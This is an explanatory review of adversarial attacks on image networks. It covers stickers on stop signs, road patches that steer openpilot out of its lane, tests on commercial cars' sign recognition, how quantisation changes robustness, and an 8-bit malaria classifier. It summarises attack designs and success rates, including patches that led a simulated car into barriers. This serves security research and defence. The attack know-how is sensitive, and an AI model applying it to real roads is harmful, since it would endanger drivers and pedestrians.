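| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti failed at five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues ran white-box attacks on classifiers, using images cropped by hand so that the sign filled each one. A car needs a detector, a model that finds and labels objects in the whole scene. When the researchers cropped the images more or less at random, the black and white stickers produced the intended label on LISA-CNN in 70% of cases instead of 100%, though 90% of the images were still misclassified. The experiment showed that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier when distance and angle change, but it did not test a complete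 driving system.

### Road patches against openpilot

Attacking a car's lane keeping is harder in one respect, because every wrong steering command changes what the camera sees next. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners add to a car by mounting a dashcam device. Its neural network finds the lane lines in each frame, and its controller steers the car towards the middle of the lane.

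An attack has to keep working while the car moves, because a single bad frame has almost no effect. The software limits steering changes to 0.25° per hundredth of a second. Even if one frame triggered a 90° steering command, the steering angle could change by only 1.25° before the next frame, and at 45 mph the car would drift by at most 0.3 millimetres.

Sato and colleagues accounted for the car's movement when optimising the patch. They started from recorded frames, calculated where the misled car would be at each moment, and warped the later frames to match. The patch imitated a dirty road repair. It used only shades of grey darker than the painted lane lines, and left those lines visible.

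The test used 40 ten-second recordings of real drives, with one attack to the left and one to the right on each. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the assumed average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. Depending on how faint the dirt pattern was, 97.5% to 100% of the 80 attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. Modelling the car's movement made the attacks much more successful. With a 36-metre patch, optimising over random views of a single frame succeeded in 50% of cases, and the full method succeeded in 100%. With a 12-metre patch, the success rates were 0% and 66%.

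The most successful patches were 5.4 metres wide, compared with 3.6 metres for a standard lane, and 24 to 36 metres long. In a driving simulator test with a longer, 70-metre patch, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

The 80 attacks were digital, and there is less physical evidence. The team printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with openpilot's camera device. The software's steering command was 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° predicted digitally, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. This confirms that the patch still works when printed and filmed, at least by a stationary camera.

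Sato and colleagues also attacked three versions of the lane-detection network. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time against the version they were designed for, but only 63% of the time on average against other versions. The main target dates from December 2019, so an attacker would probably have to design new patches for current software. Five input filters, including JPEG compression and blurring, weakened the attack only at settings that also disrupted normal lane keeping. Openpilot runs on a dashcam, which makes it close to the small-device case, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of model size or numerical precision.

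### Sign recognition in commercial cars

Manufacturers generally keep their sign-recognition models secret, so an attacker has to design the stickers on a stand-in model and rely on the attack transferring to the real one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from leading brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year, to find out whether such attacks work on cars in general. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper does not reveal which result belongs to which car.

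They tested three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. For each attack, they computed stickers on two stand-in detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both. This made 30 combinations of attack, stand-in, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times.

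Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but fooled none of these four.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked a third of the time would still fail all three about 30% of the time. The overall pattern is much better supported, since it rests on 84 failed runs. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts all the sales of five brands, whereas the team tested one model from each of four.

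Part of the explanation is how the cars store signs. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Once the software detects a sign, it apparently keeps the sign and its location in memory until the car has passed. A hiding attack therefore fails if the software detects the sign even once as the car approaches.

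Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and that the attack works on each stretch with probability p. If the stretches are independent, the chances of overall success are:

hiding a real sign: pᵐ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and a false-sign attack about 97% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues recalculated older results with a more general version of these formulas. The success rate of one white-box hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. The average for transfer attacks between research models fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. These corrected figures may be too low, since an attack that works on one stretch probably has a better than average chance of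 working on the next.

However, memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The car without it also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car the researchers fooled had it. Some of the attacks must have failed because the stickers did not transfer to an unknown model.

The slow test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but only about four at 30 mph. If storing a sign takes one second, a hiding attack with p = 0.9 would succeed about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% at 30 mph. The true risk on the road could therefore be higher than 6.67%, at least for cars with memory.

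Making a false sign appear should be easier than hiding a real one. By the same calculation, one such attack would succeed 87.6% of the time against a known model and 64.2% of the time when transferred to other models. But Wang and colleagues tested only sign-hiding attacks on actual cars, so these figures are predictions from research models.

Newer work still reports strong transfer between research models. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that transfer from YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN and vice versa, on two public image datasets. The commercial tests show that such results may predict little about a production car.

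### Patches on low-precision networks

The commercial tests do not reveal how precisely the cars' networks store their numbers. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, tested the effect of precision directly, though on everyday images rather than road scenes. They computed patches on 32-bit networks and pasted them into pictures for versions that they had prepared with quantisation-aware training. Each patch measured 6 by 6 pixels, about 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture. The table gives the success rates of two patch attacks, LAVAN and GAP:

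| Network | LAVAN: 32-bit | 8-bit | 2-bit | GAP: 32-bit | 8-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 74.2% | 84.7% | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| VGG-19 | 89.0% | 85.6% | 77.2% | 95.8% | 59.7% | 40.7% |
| VGG-16 | 87.2% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 95.7% | 64.2% | 48.9% |

Guesmi and colleagues conclude that patches remain highly effective across precisions, but this is truer of LAVAN than of GAP. At 8 bits, LAVAN's success rate falls by only two to four percentage points, while GAP's falls by about a third. GAP still fools the 8-bit networks more than half the time, and an attacker who optimised the patch on the 8-bit network itself would probably do better.

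Some of the drop in attack success may come from training rather than rounding. Quantisation-aware training changes the weights, so the target is less like the network on which the attacker designed the patch. In a separate test with 8-by-8 patches, the LAVAN attack succeeded 88.2% of the time at full precision, 85.2% after 8-bit post-training quantisation and 81.6% after 8-bit quantisation-aware training. This fits the explanation, because post-training quantisation keeps the weights close to the originals.

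The large local change made by a patch survives rounding because it is much bigger than the rounding error, which is at most half a step. A patch can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 255 steps at 8 bits. At 2 bits, the same change still spans all four levels. If the patch produces an activation above the quantised range, clipping sets it to the maximum, which is still a strong response. A faint perturbation depends on many small shifts adding up, and rounding can erase or enlarge those shifts.

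There is less evidence that low precision weakens faint perturbations. Guesmi and colleagues take this claim from earlier work and do not measure the effect. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) compared the gradients of full-precision and quantised networks, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For patches, the score was 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits. For pixel-level attacks, it was 0.08 at 2 bits, only slightly lower than for patches. Costa and Pinto found that perturbations generally transferred poorly from float32 networks to integer versions. But Huckelberry and colleagues designed perturbations on an imitation of the quantised device and found that they transferred equally well to 8-bit and full-precision models. The model used to design the perturbations may therefore affect transfer as much as the rounding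 does.

Guesmi and colleagues offer another reason why patches transfer. The gradients of networks at different precisions point in almost unrelated directions, but maps of those gradients contain similar edges and textures. Their measure of this similarity stays between 0.80 and 0.82 for every pair of precisions, so the similarity may explain why patches transfer at all, but it cannot explain why they become less effective as the number of bits falls.

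Their defence, also called TriQDef, trains one set of weights at several precisions, includes patched pictures in the training, and penalises similar features and gradients across precisions. Against LAVAN patches unlike those in training, it cut the attack's success on 2-bit CIFAR-10 networks to 27.3%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary training on patched pictures. Without the penalty on similar features, the rate was 55.9%, which suggests that similar features do help attacks transfer. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 2.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary quantisation-aware training. The defence adds no work at run time, which is valuable in a car that must finish each frame before the next arrives. These results do not show how well it would work against a printed patch on a road.

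### Bad conditions and deliberate attacks

A quantised model can also fail in fog or at dusk, with no attacker involved. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) measured this kind of failure in networks with weights rounded to 4 bits. Their example is a corrupted stop sign that a full-precision model reads correctly but a quantised model mistakes for "no entrance". However, their measurements come from general image collections, one with artificial noise, blur and weather effects and another with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

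Rounding lowered the accuracy of DeiT-Small, a compact transformer network, by less than one percentage point on unaltered pictures, from 79.85% to 78.94%. On pictures with severely altered contrast, it lowered accuracy by 5.62 points, from 39.46% to 33.84%, the worst case the researchers reported. The altered contrast had a much larger effect than the rounding, lowering the full-precision model's accuracy by about 40 points.

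ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points on pictures with severe impulse noise, but its file shrank only from 97.79 to 91.02 megabytes, so the procedure had evidently left most of its weights unrounded. The small loss therefore does not show that convolutional networks are safe. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also trained a small correction to the final layer, without corrupted pictures. It recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points that DeiT-Small had lost. On ResNet-50 it added 7.37 points, far more than the model had lost to rounding, so the correction must do more than repair rounding errors.

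Bad conditions and attacks need different tests. Fog does not depend on the model's weights, so average accuracy over many foggy pictures is a reasonable measure of the risk, but it is a poor measure of how well the model withstands a deliberate search for failures. Low precision may also affect the two in opposite ways. In Guesmi and colleagues' experiments, patches became less effective as precision fell, whereas Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found that noise and poor contrast became more harmful. The networks and pictures differed, so the comparison is tentative, but a quantised model that passes one test could well fail the other.

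### Whether the rest of the car limits the harm

A car can guard against a model's error on a single frame by combining frames, checking one sensor against another, braking automatically or relying on the driver. Each safeguard helps against some attacks, but the evidence does not support trusting all of them.

Combining predictions across frames helps only if the attack fails in enough of them. The black and white stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign produced the wrong label in 84.8% of the frames from a moving car, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. Storing detected signs protects much better against attacks that hide signs, but it makes false signs more dangerous, since a single detection is enough to store one.

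A second kind of sensor would be harder to fool with a printed pattern. Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, can detect lane markings, and a detailed map can show that a lane does not bend where the camera model predicts it does. In 2020, Sato and colleagues found that driver-assistance systems in consumer cars generally used neither. Wang and colleagues later checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with camera-based sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any other source of data. Manuals may leave out technical details, so this is only weak evidence that those brands rely on cameras alone to recognise signs.

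Sato and colleagues tested the remaining safety features on a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot installed. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and drove at about 28 mph. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane-departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic braking never engaged.

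The researchers fed a recorded attack into the software after the lane-detection step rather than testing a real patch, so the trial assumes that a patch on the road would have worked. Cardboard may also be harder for a car's radar to detect than a metal vehicle. The trial does show that a safety feature offers no independent protection if it depends on the model under attack.

Once the car starts to drift, 0.9 seconds is too short for a driver to respond. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over on seeing the patch, before the attack took effect, even with the most visible pattern. For the fainter patterns, the share was below 15% at 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a clean road repair. Drivers are a better safeguard against attacks on signs, because a person can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it and can stop even if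 the dashboard shows nothing.

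## How lower precision can shrink or amplify an attack

Rounding barely affects a large patch, but a faint perturbation can be about as small as the rounding steps. Rounding can then shrink or amplify the perturbation, depending on where each pixel's value falls between steps.

Reducing a picture from 256 brightness levels to 16 can erase an attacker's change to some pixels and enlarge it in others. The remaining levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255, and each pixel moves to the nearest one. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 8 levels, a pixel that goes from 10 to 18 rounds to 17 either way, so the change disappears. A pixel that goes from 20 to 28 rounds to 17 before the attack and to 34 after it, so the change grows to 17 levels. If the pixel values are evenly spread, the change disappears for about 53% of pixels and becomes 17 levels for the other 47%, so the average change is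 still 8. With all 256 levels, rounding doesn't remove any of the change because 8 levels is a whole number of steps.

Although the average stays the same, the L2 size of the perturbation grows, because L2 gives more weight to large changes. For evenly spread values, a change d and a step of width S:

mean squared change after rounding = d² + r·(S − r)

Here r is the remainder when d is divided by S. In the example, the mean square rises from 64 to 64 + 8·9 = 136. The extra term is never negative, so rounding can shrink the L2 size only if the values cluster away from the points where rounding switches levels. The black background of an X-ray forms such a cluster, since 0 and 8 both round to 0. The extra term never exceeds S²/4, so it adds little when a perturbation spans many steps.

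Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) call the disappearance of a perturbation "quantization value shift" in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. Costa and Pinto use "quantization shift" for both the removal of small perturbations and the amplification of larger ones. The extreme case is a network that reads every input as 0 or 1. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a perturbation to such a network has no effect unless it pushes some value across a threshold.

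### Error amplification

Earlier researchers had defended networks by reducing the number of intensity levels in the input picture. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) asked why rounding inside the network did not help in the same way. They rounded the activations of a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer image network, and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. With 5-bit activations, the network was as accurate as the full-precision version on unaltered pictures, but about 9 percentage points less accurate under attack. For VGG-16, the gap under attack was about 25 points.

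To find the cause, they compared the Wide ResNet's first-layer activations for 128 pictures and their adversarial versions. Rounding to 3 bits brought the two sets of activations closer together when the attack budget was small, but pushed them further apart when it exceeded 3 brightness levels. Rounding probably helps at small budgets because many activations lie at or near 0, where a small change rounds away. They cluster there because the network sets negative activations to 0.

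The difference also grows with depth. If each layer can stretch a difference by a factor k, L layers can stretch it by k^L. A factor of 1.2 over 20 layers gives about 38, so a perturbation that starts out smaller than one rounding step may span many steps in the later layers. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification, and found it more severe with fewer bits in VGG-16. Full-precision networks stretch differences too, so stretching alone cannot explain why the quantised ones did worse. Coarse rounding can also add error at every layer, which the next layers then stretch.

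The Lipschitz constant measures how much a function can stretch a difference. It is the smallest k for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂

A function with a constant of 1 or less never enlarges a difference between inputs. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this bound "significantly loose". Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The factor of 38 is likewise a worst case, and the actual increase may be smaller.

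A small constant can guarantee a prediction. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the condition for an L2 budget ε:

√2 · k · ε < margin

The margin is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74. A network with k = 1 is certain to keep its answer under this change if its margin is above about 2.5, while a network with k = 38 needs a margin above about 93 for the same guarantee.

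### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues tried to keep every layer's constant at or below 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant under the L2 norm is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can lengthen any vector. Computing this value throughout training would take too long, so they added a penalty to the training loss instead:

total loss = ordinary loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

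The sum runs over all layers, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, W leaves the length of every vector unchanged.

The penalty encourages this property but does not guarantee it, especially in convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the picture. Lin and colleagues flatten the filters into a matrix and apply the penalty to that matrix. A 3-by-3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3 has the length the penalty favours, which is 1, but it still triples a uniform change in brightness.

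The table gives the accuracy of the Wide ResNet with and without the penalty (β = 0.001):

| Training | Pictures | Full precision | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary | FGSM, ε = 8 | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| With penalty | Unaltered | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
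| With penalty | FGSM, ε = 8 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

The penalty removed the disadvantage of low precision, but rounding contributed little to the improvement. The penalty raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, and rounding added at most another 2.7.

These figures all come from FGSM, a weak attack, so the ranking by number of bits shows only how well the networks resist weak attacks. Under PGD, a stronger attack, at the same budget of ε = 8, the ordinary full-precision network kept 1% accuracy and a 1-bit network with a slightly stronger penalty kept 4%, which is too little for a useful comparison. At ε = 2 they kept 56% and 62%, but PGD took only two steps there, so a longer attack might have lowered both.

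Lin and colleagues also say that their method consistently improves robustness to transfer attacks, but in their own CIFAR-10 results for networks without adversarial training, it lowered accuracy in five of six transfer tests, in one case from 64% to 50%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it made almost no difference.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Rounding the weights changes where the network draws the boundaries between classes but, unlike rounding the activations, does not round the perturbation. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) built a geometric model of this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*. A network with few possible weight values cannot draw very fine boundaries, so its regions should be larger and pictures should on average lie further from the nearest boundary.

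The model makes several assumptions:

- The possible inputs fill a cube with n dimensions, one for each pixel.
- The boundaries divide it into regular simplices of equal size. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three.
- The pictures are spread evenly within each region.
- The regions' edges have length √n · 2^(−q), where q is the number of bits per weight.

The average L2 distance from a picture to the nearest boundary is then about

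1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

Each extra bit halves the distance. The assumption about edge length is the most doubtful, because it holds only if a network uses all its available precision to divide up the space. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and 1-bit weights, the formula gives a distance of about 0.000016. In the experiments described next, some attacks more than 10,000 times larger than this had little effect on accuracy. Gorsline and colleagues therefore treat their model as a worst case.

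Small networks with one hidden layer of 100 units were tested with FGSM attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. More bits gave higher accuracy under very weak attacks, probably because finer boundaries separate similar digits better, but lower accuracy under stronger attacks. The two effects balanced at a "critical attack strength" of 0.01 per pixel, or 0.28 in L2 distance.

On a second task, separating two interlocking spirals, the critical strength was 0.18 in L2 distance. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell to about 0% and then rose again. FGSM always moves a point by the full budget, so it could push the point through the wrong spiral and back into the right one. An attack that stopped earlier would have succeeded, so the rise in accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

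*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports the opposite pattern. It tested ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet against several attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. The 2-bit and 4-bit versions were more accurate than the 32-bit one at small attack budgets, but their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew. This resembles what Lin and colleagues saw with rounded activations. Both studies agree with Gorsline and colleagues that the effect of low precision depends on attack strength, but disagree with them on whether it helps against weaker or stronger attacks. A result at one budget therefore may not hold at others.

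### Very low precision under better attacks

Bernhard and colleagues compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with 1 to 4 bits for both weights and activations. BIM is PGD without the random start. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest L2 change that fools the network. SPSA needs no gradient and estimates the slope by nudging all the pixels at once. The table gives accuracy under each attack:

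| Attack | 32-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 18% | 19% | 66% |
| BIM | 7% | 6% | 6% | 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | 0% | 73% | 83% | 56% |

FGSM and BIM make the 1-bit network look robust, and ZOO makes all the quantised networks look robust. SPSA, with the same limit as FGSM and BIM of about 0.03 per pixel, cut the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16% and the other networks' to zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no such limit, and its successful changes to the 1-bit network's pictures reached 0.08 on average, so the 11% accuracy it left is not directly comparable. The 1-bit network may have been slightly harder to fool, but it classified only 79% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89% for the 32-bit network.

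Bernhard and colleagues saw no sign of masking when they rounded only the weights, but Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found it in networks with 1-bit weights. It occurred because these networks can give one class a far higher score than the others, and the gradient then vanishes when the software converts the scores to probabilities. This is a different cause from the staircase that rounded activations produce.

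Suppose the correct class scores 200 and the only other class scores 0. The probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores 0. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss is zero. Dividing both scores by 100 gives 2 and 0, which lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.88. The predicted class is the same, but the gradient is no longer zero, so the attacker can use it.

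Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the scores in this way and ran PGD at ε = 8. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 26.86% to 0.00% for MobileNet-V2 and from 47.32% to 0.00% for VGG-16. Ordinary PGD with 20 random starting points instead of one still left VGG-16 with 38.49% accuracy.

The difference between the two studies may come from how they treated the first and last layers. Bernhard and colleagues kept them at full precision, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan rounded every layer in their CIFAR-10 networks. When Gupta and Ajanthan kept the first and last layers of ImageNet networks at full precision and added scaling factors between layers, ordinary PGD succeeded completely.

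### The pipeline and the metric

A network's history before and during quantisation can matter more than its number of bits. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that this explained why earlier studies disagreed. They prepared versions of ResNet-20, a small network, in different ways and attacked them with PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Robust" here means that the starting network had already gone through adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under attack:

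| Starting network | Quantisation | 32-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Post-training | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Robust | Post-training | 46.43% | 46.58% | 47.74% | 47.84% |
| Robust | With ordinary training | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Random weights | With adversarial training | 46.83% | 46.79% | 46.48% | 45.83% |
| Ordinary | With adversarial training | 41.25% | 36.89% | 37.14% | 50.29% |
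| Robust | With adversarial training | 46.34% | 47.36% | 47.57% | 48.48% |

Simple conversion preserved the robustness of an adversarially trained network, whereas quantisation-aware training on ordinary pictures destroyed it. That loss was about 46 points, far larger than most differences between bit widths. With adversarial training, using fewer bits slightly lowered accuracy when the network started from random weights and slightly raised it when the network was already robust. Li and colleagues write that post-training quantisation of a robust network lowers its robustness as the number of bits falls, but their figures show a rise from 46.43% to 47.84%. That rise is weak evidence, because each figure has a sampling error of about half a point on a test set of 10,000 pictures.

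Whether lower precision helps also depends on the attack budget. At ε = 1/255, rounding only the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33.47 points, and rounding only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31. Some of the larger gain could be due to masking. A result in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* is even more suspicious. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, a network with ordinary quantisation-aware training kept 52.64% accuracy, compared with 3.21% at full precision. Networks that Li and colleagues trained in the same general way, starting from ordinary or random weights, kept at most 0.01% at almost the same budget.

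Accuracy under attack can also be misleading on its own. The network with the highest figure in the table, 50.29%, classified only 64.95% of unaltered pictures correctly, about 11 points less than the 4-bit version of the robust network after simple conversion. *AERIAL* contains a more extreme case, a brain-signal network with 70% of its weights removed. Its accuracy under attack was the highest of any version of that network, at 24.01%, but its accuracy without an attack was only 25.96%, and guessing among the four classes would give 25%. Measuring the drop in accuracy would make this nearly useless network look even better, so an evaluation needs to report accuracy both with and without an attack.

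### What happens at eight bits

Most of the large effects above occurred at 5 bits or fewer. For the same activation range, an 8-bit step is about 36 times narrower than a 3-bit step, so rounding can shrink or enlarge a perturbation by much less.

In the two 8-bit comparisons that used PGD, quantisation had almost no effect on accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues found that simple conversion of the robust network to 8 bits changed this accuracy by 0.15 points. In *AERIAL*, where PGD took 20 steps from each of five random starts, post-training quantisation to int8 lowered it by 0.26 points for one network and 0.31 for another. In a preliminary test, 50 steps did no more damage than 10, so more steps would probably not have changed the result.

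The gradients support this. The similarity between the 32-bit and int8 gradients was 0.998 for one *AERIAL* network and 0.996 for the other, where 1 means the same direction. Bernhard and colleagues found similarities close to 0 between the gradients of their 32-bit network and those of their 1- to 4-bit networks. But they trained each network separately, so some of that difference may come from training rather than rounding.

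## An 8-bit malaria classifier under attack

A 2026 study of malaria diagnosis found that rounding its network to 8 bits gave no advantage over the full-precision original against PGD attacks, although the 8-bit version had looked far harder to fool in earlier tests with FGSM.

The World Health Organization estimates that malaria caused 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths in 2025, according to a release carried by allAfrica (2026). The standard test is to examine a stained blood smear under a microscope. This takes 20 to 30 minutes according to *MalariaNet* (2026), a study of malaria detection on microcontrollers, and trained microscopists are scarce where the disease is common. A small device that could read smears without an internet connection would therefore be useful.

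### The networks and their conversion

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested three networks on a public collection of 27,558 pictures of single red blood cells, half of them infected. They randomly assigned 70% of the pictures to training, 15% to validation and 15% (about 4,130) to the final test.

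MobileNetV3 is a compact convolutional network. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how much each patch should influence the others. ViT-Tiny compares every patch with every other, while Swin-Tiny compares patches only within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can spread across the picture. All three started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs.

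The team then applied dynamic post-training quantisation, which rounds activations only at run time. The main results without an attack were:

| Network | Size | Time per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, float32 | 6.21 MB | 11.69 ms | 96.26% |
| MobileNetV3, int8 | 6.21 MB | 11.06 ms | 96.26% |
| Swin-Tiny, float32 | 110.14 MB | 104.15 ms | 98.01% |
| Swin-Tiny, int8 | 27.89 MB | 103.46 ms | 98.04% |

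Converting Swin-Tiny to 8-bit cut it to about a quarter of its size and barely changed its accuracy. Hasan and colleagues give the 8-bit accuracy as 98.04% in their table but 97.90% in their text, a difference of about six test images, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

MobileNetV3 kept the same size and accuracy because the conversion changed little of it. The team used PyTorch's dynamic method to quantise only linear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. MobileNetV3 consists almost entirely of convolutions, which this method does not cover, according to PyTorch's documentation, *Quantization*. Storing all its weights in 8 bits would have shrunk the file to about 1.6 megabytes. The "int8" MobileNetV3 is therefore close to an ordinary float32 network, so its results are not evidence about 8-bit convolutional networks. Even in Swin-Tiny, the values between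 linear layers stayed in floating point, so the findings may not apply to chips that use integers throughout.

Swin-Tiny ran less than 1% faster after conversion. It needs about 77 times as many multiplications per picture as MobileNetV3 and took about nine times as long. Hasan and colleagues consider a tenth of a second acceptable for screening single images, which seems reasonable, although 1,000 cells from one smear would take nearly two minutes. They measured these times on a four-core x86 processor, the kind found in laptops and servers, and a phone could be considerably slower.

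The reported peak memory of 0.01 megabytes for Swin-Tiny cannot be right, because a single 224-by-224-pixel input image takes 0.6 megabytes in float32. Hasan and colleagues measured memory with Python's *tracemalloc*, which does not track the arrays that PyTorch allocates in compiled code. The model's 27.89 megabytes of weights would not fit on a microcontroller, although the team concludes that it cannot run out of memory on one. The *MalariaNet* team did run a network on a microcontroller. It had only 23.5 kilobytes of weights, but needed 489 kilobytes of working memory and took 816 milliseconds per cell.

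The accuracy figures are probably a little too high as well. The 27,558 cells come from only about 200 slides, so a random split puts cells with the same staining and lighting into both the training and test sets. When *MalariaNet* kept all the cells from each slide together, the accuracy of all eight networks it tested fell, by 0.25 to 1.45 percentage points. Most of these drops were no larger than the variation between training runs, but their consistency suggests a real effect. Large networks pre-trained on ImageNet lost the least, so Swin-Tiny's 98% is unlikely to be far off.

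### Blur, noise and unfamiliar cells

Cheap microscopes often produce poor images, so Hasan and colleagues added defocus blur and sensor noise. The 8-bit Swin-Tiny performed almost the same as the float32 version at every level. Under the strongest blur, Swin-Tiny was 98.2% accurate and MobileNetV3 was 95.9% accurate. The researchers credit Swin-Tiny's attention mechanism with reducing the effect of the blur.

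However, the mild blur caused hardly any damage to buffer. MobileNetV3 lost less than half a percentage point, and Swin-Tiny did slightly better than on the original pictures. *MalariaNet* used a harsher test that combined faults such as colour casts, noise, blur and low resolution. At the highest level, even the most resistant of its eight networks lost about 19 points. The mild blur test shows that rounding did no extra harm under easy conditions, but it did not test difficult ones.

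Hasan and colleagues also showed Swin-Tiny 3,500 pictures of white blood cells, which a safe system should flag as unfamiliar. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of the malaria pictures as familiar, the float32 version also accepted 51.5% of the white blood cells and the 8-bit version accepted 52.3%, so rounding made little difference. The researchers call this rejection "excellent", but it was poor, since both versions accepted more than half of the unfamiliar cells.

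To compare the two versions statistically, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the pictures on which the versions disagree:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pictures that only the float32 version got right, and c is the number that only the 8-bit version got right. The test gave p = 0.0918, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers took this as proof of "statistical equivalence". But a non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference. If the versions disagreed on 20 pictures and the float32 version was right on 14 of them, the statistic would be 3.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance, even though the float32 version was right more than twice as often as the 8-bit version on those pictures.

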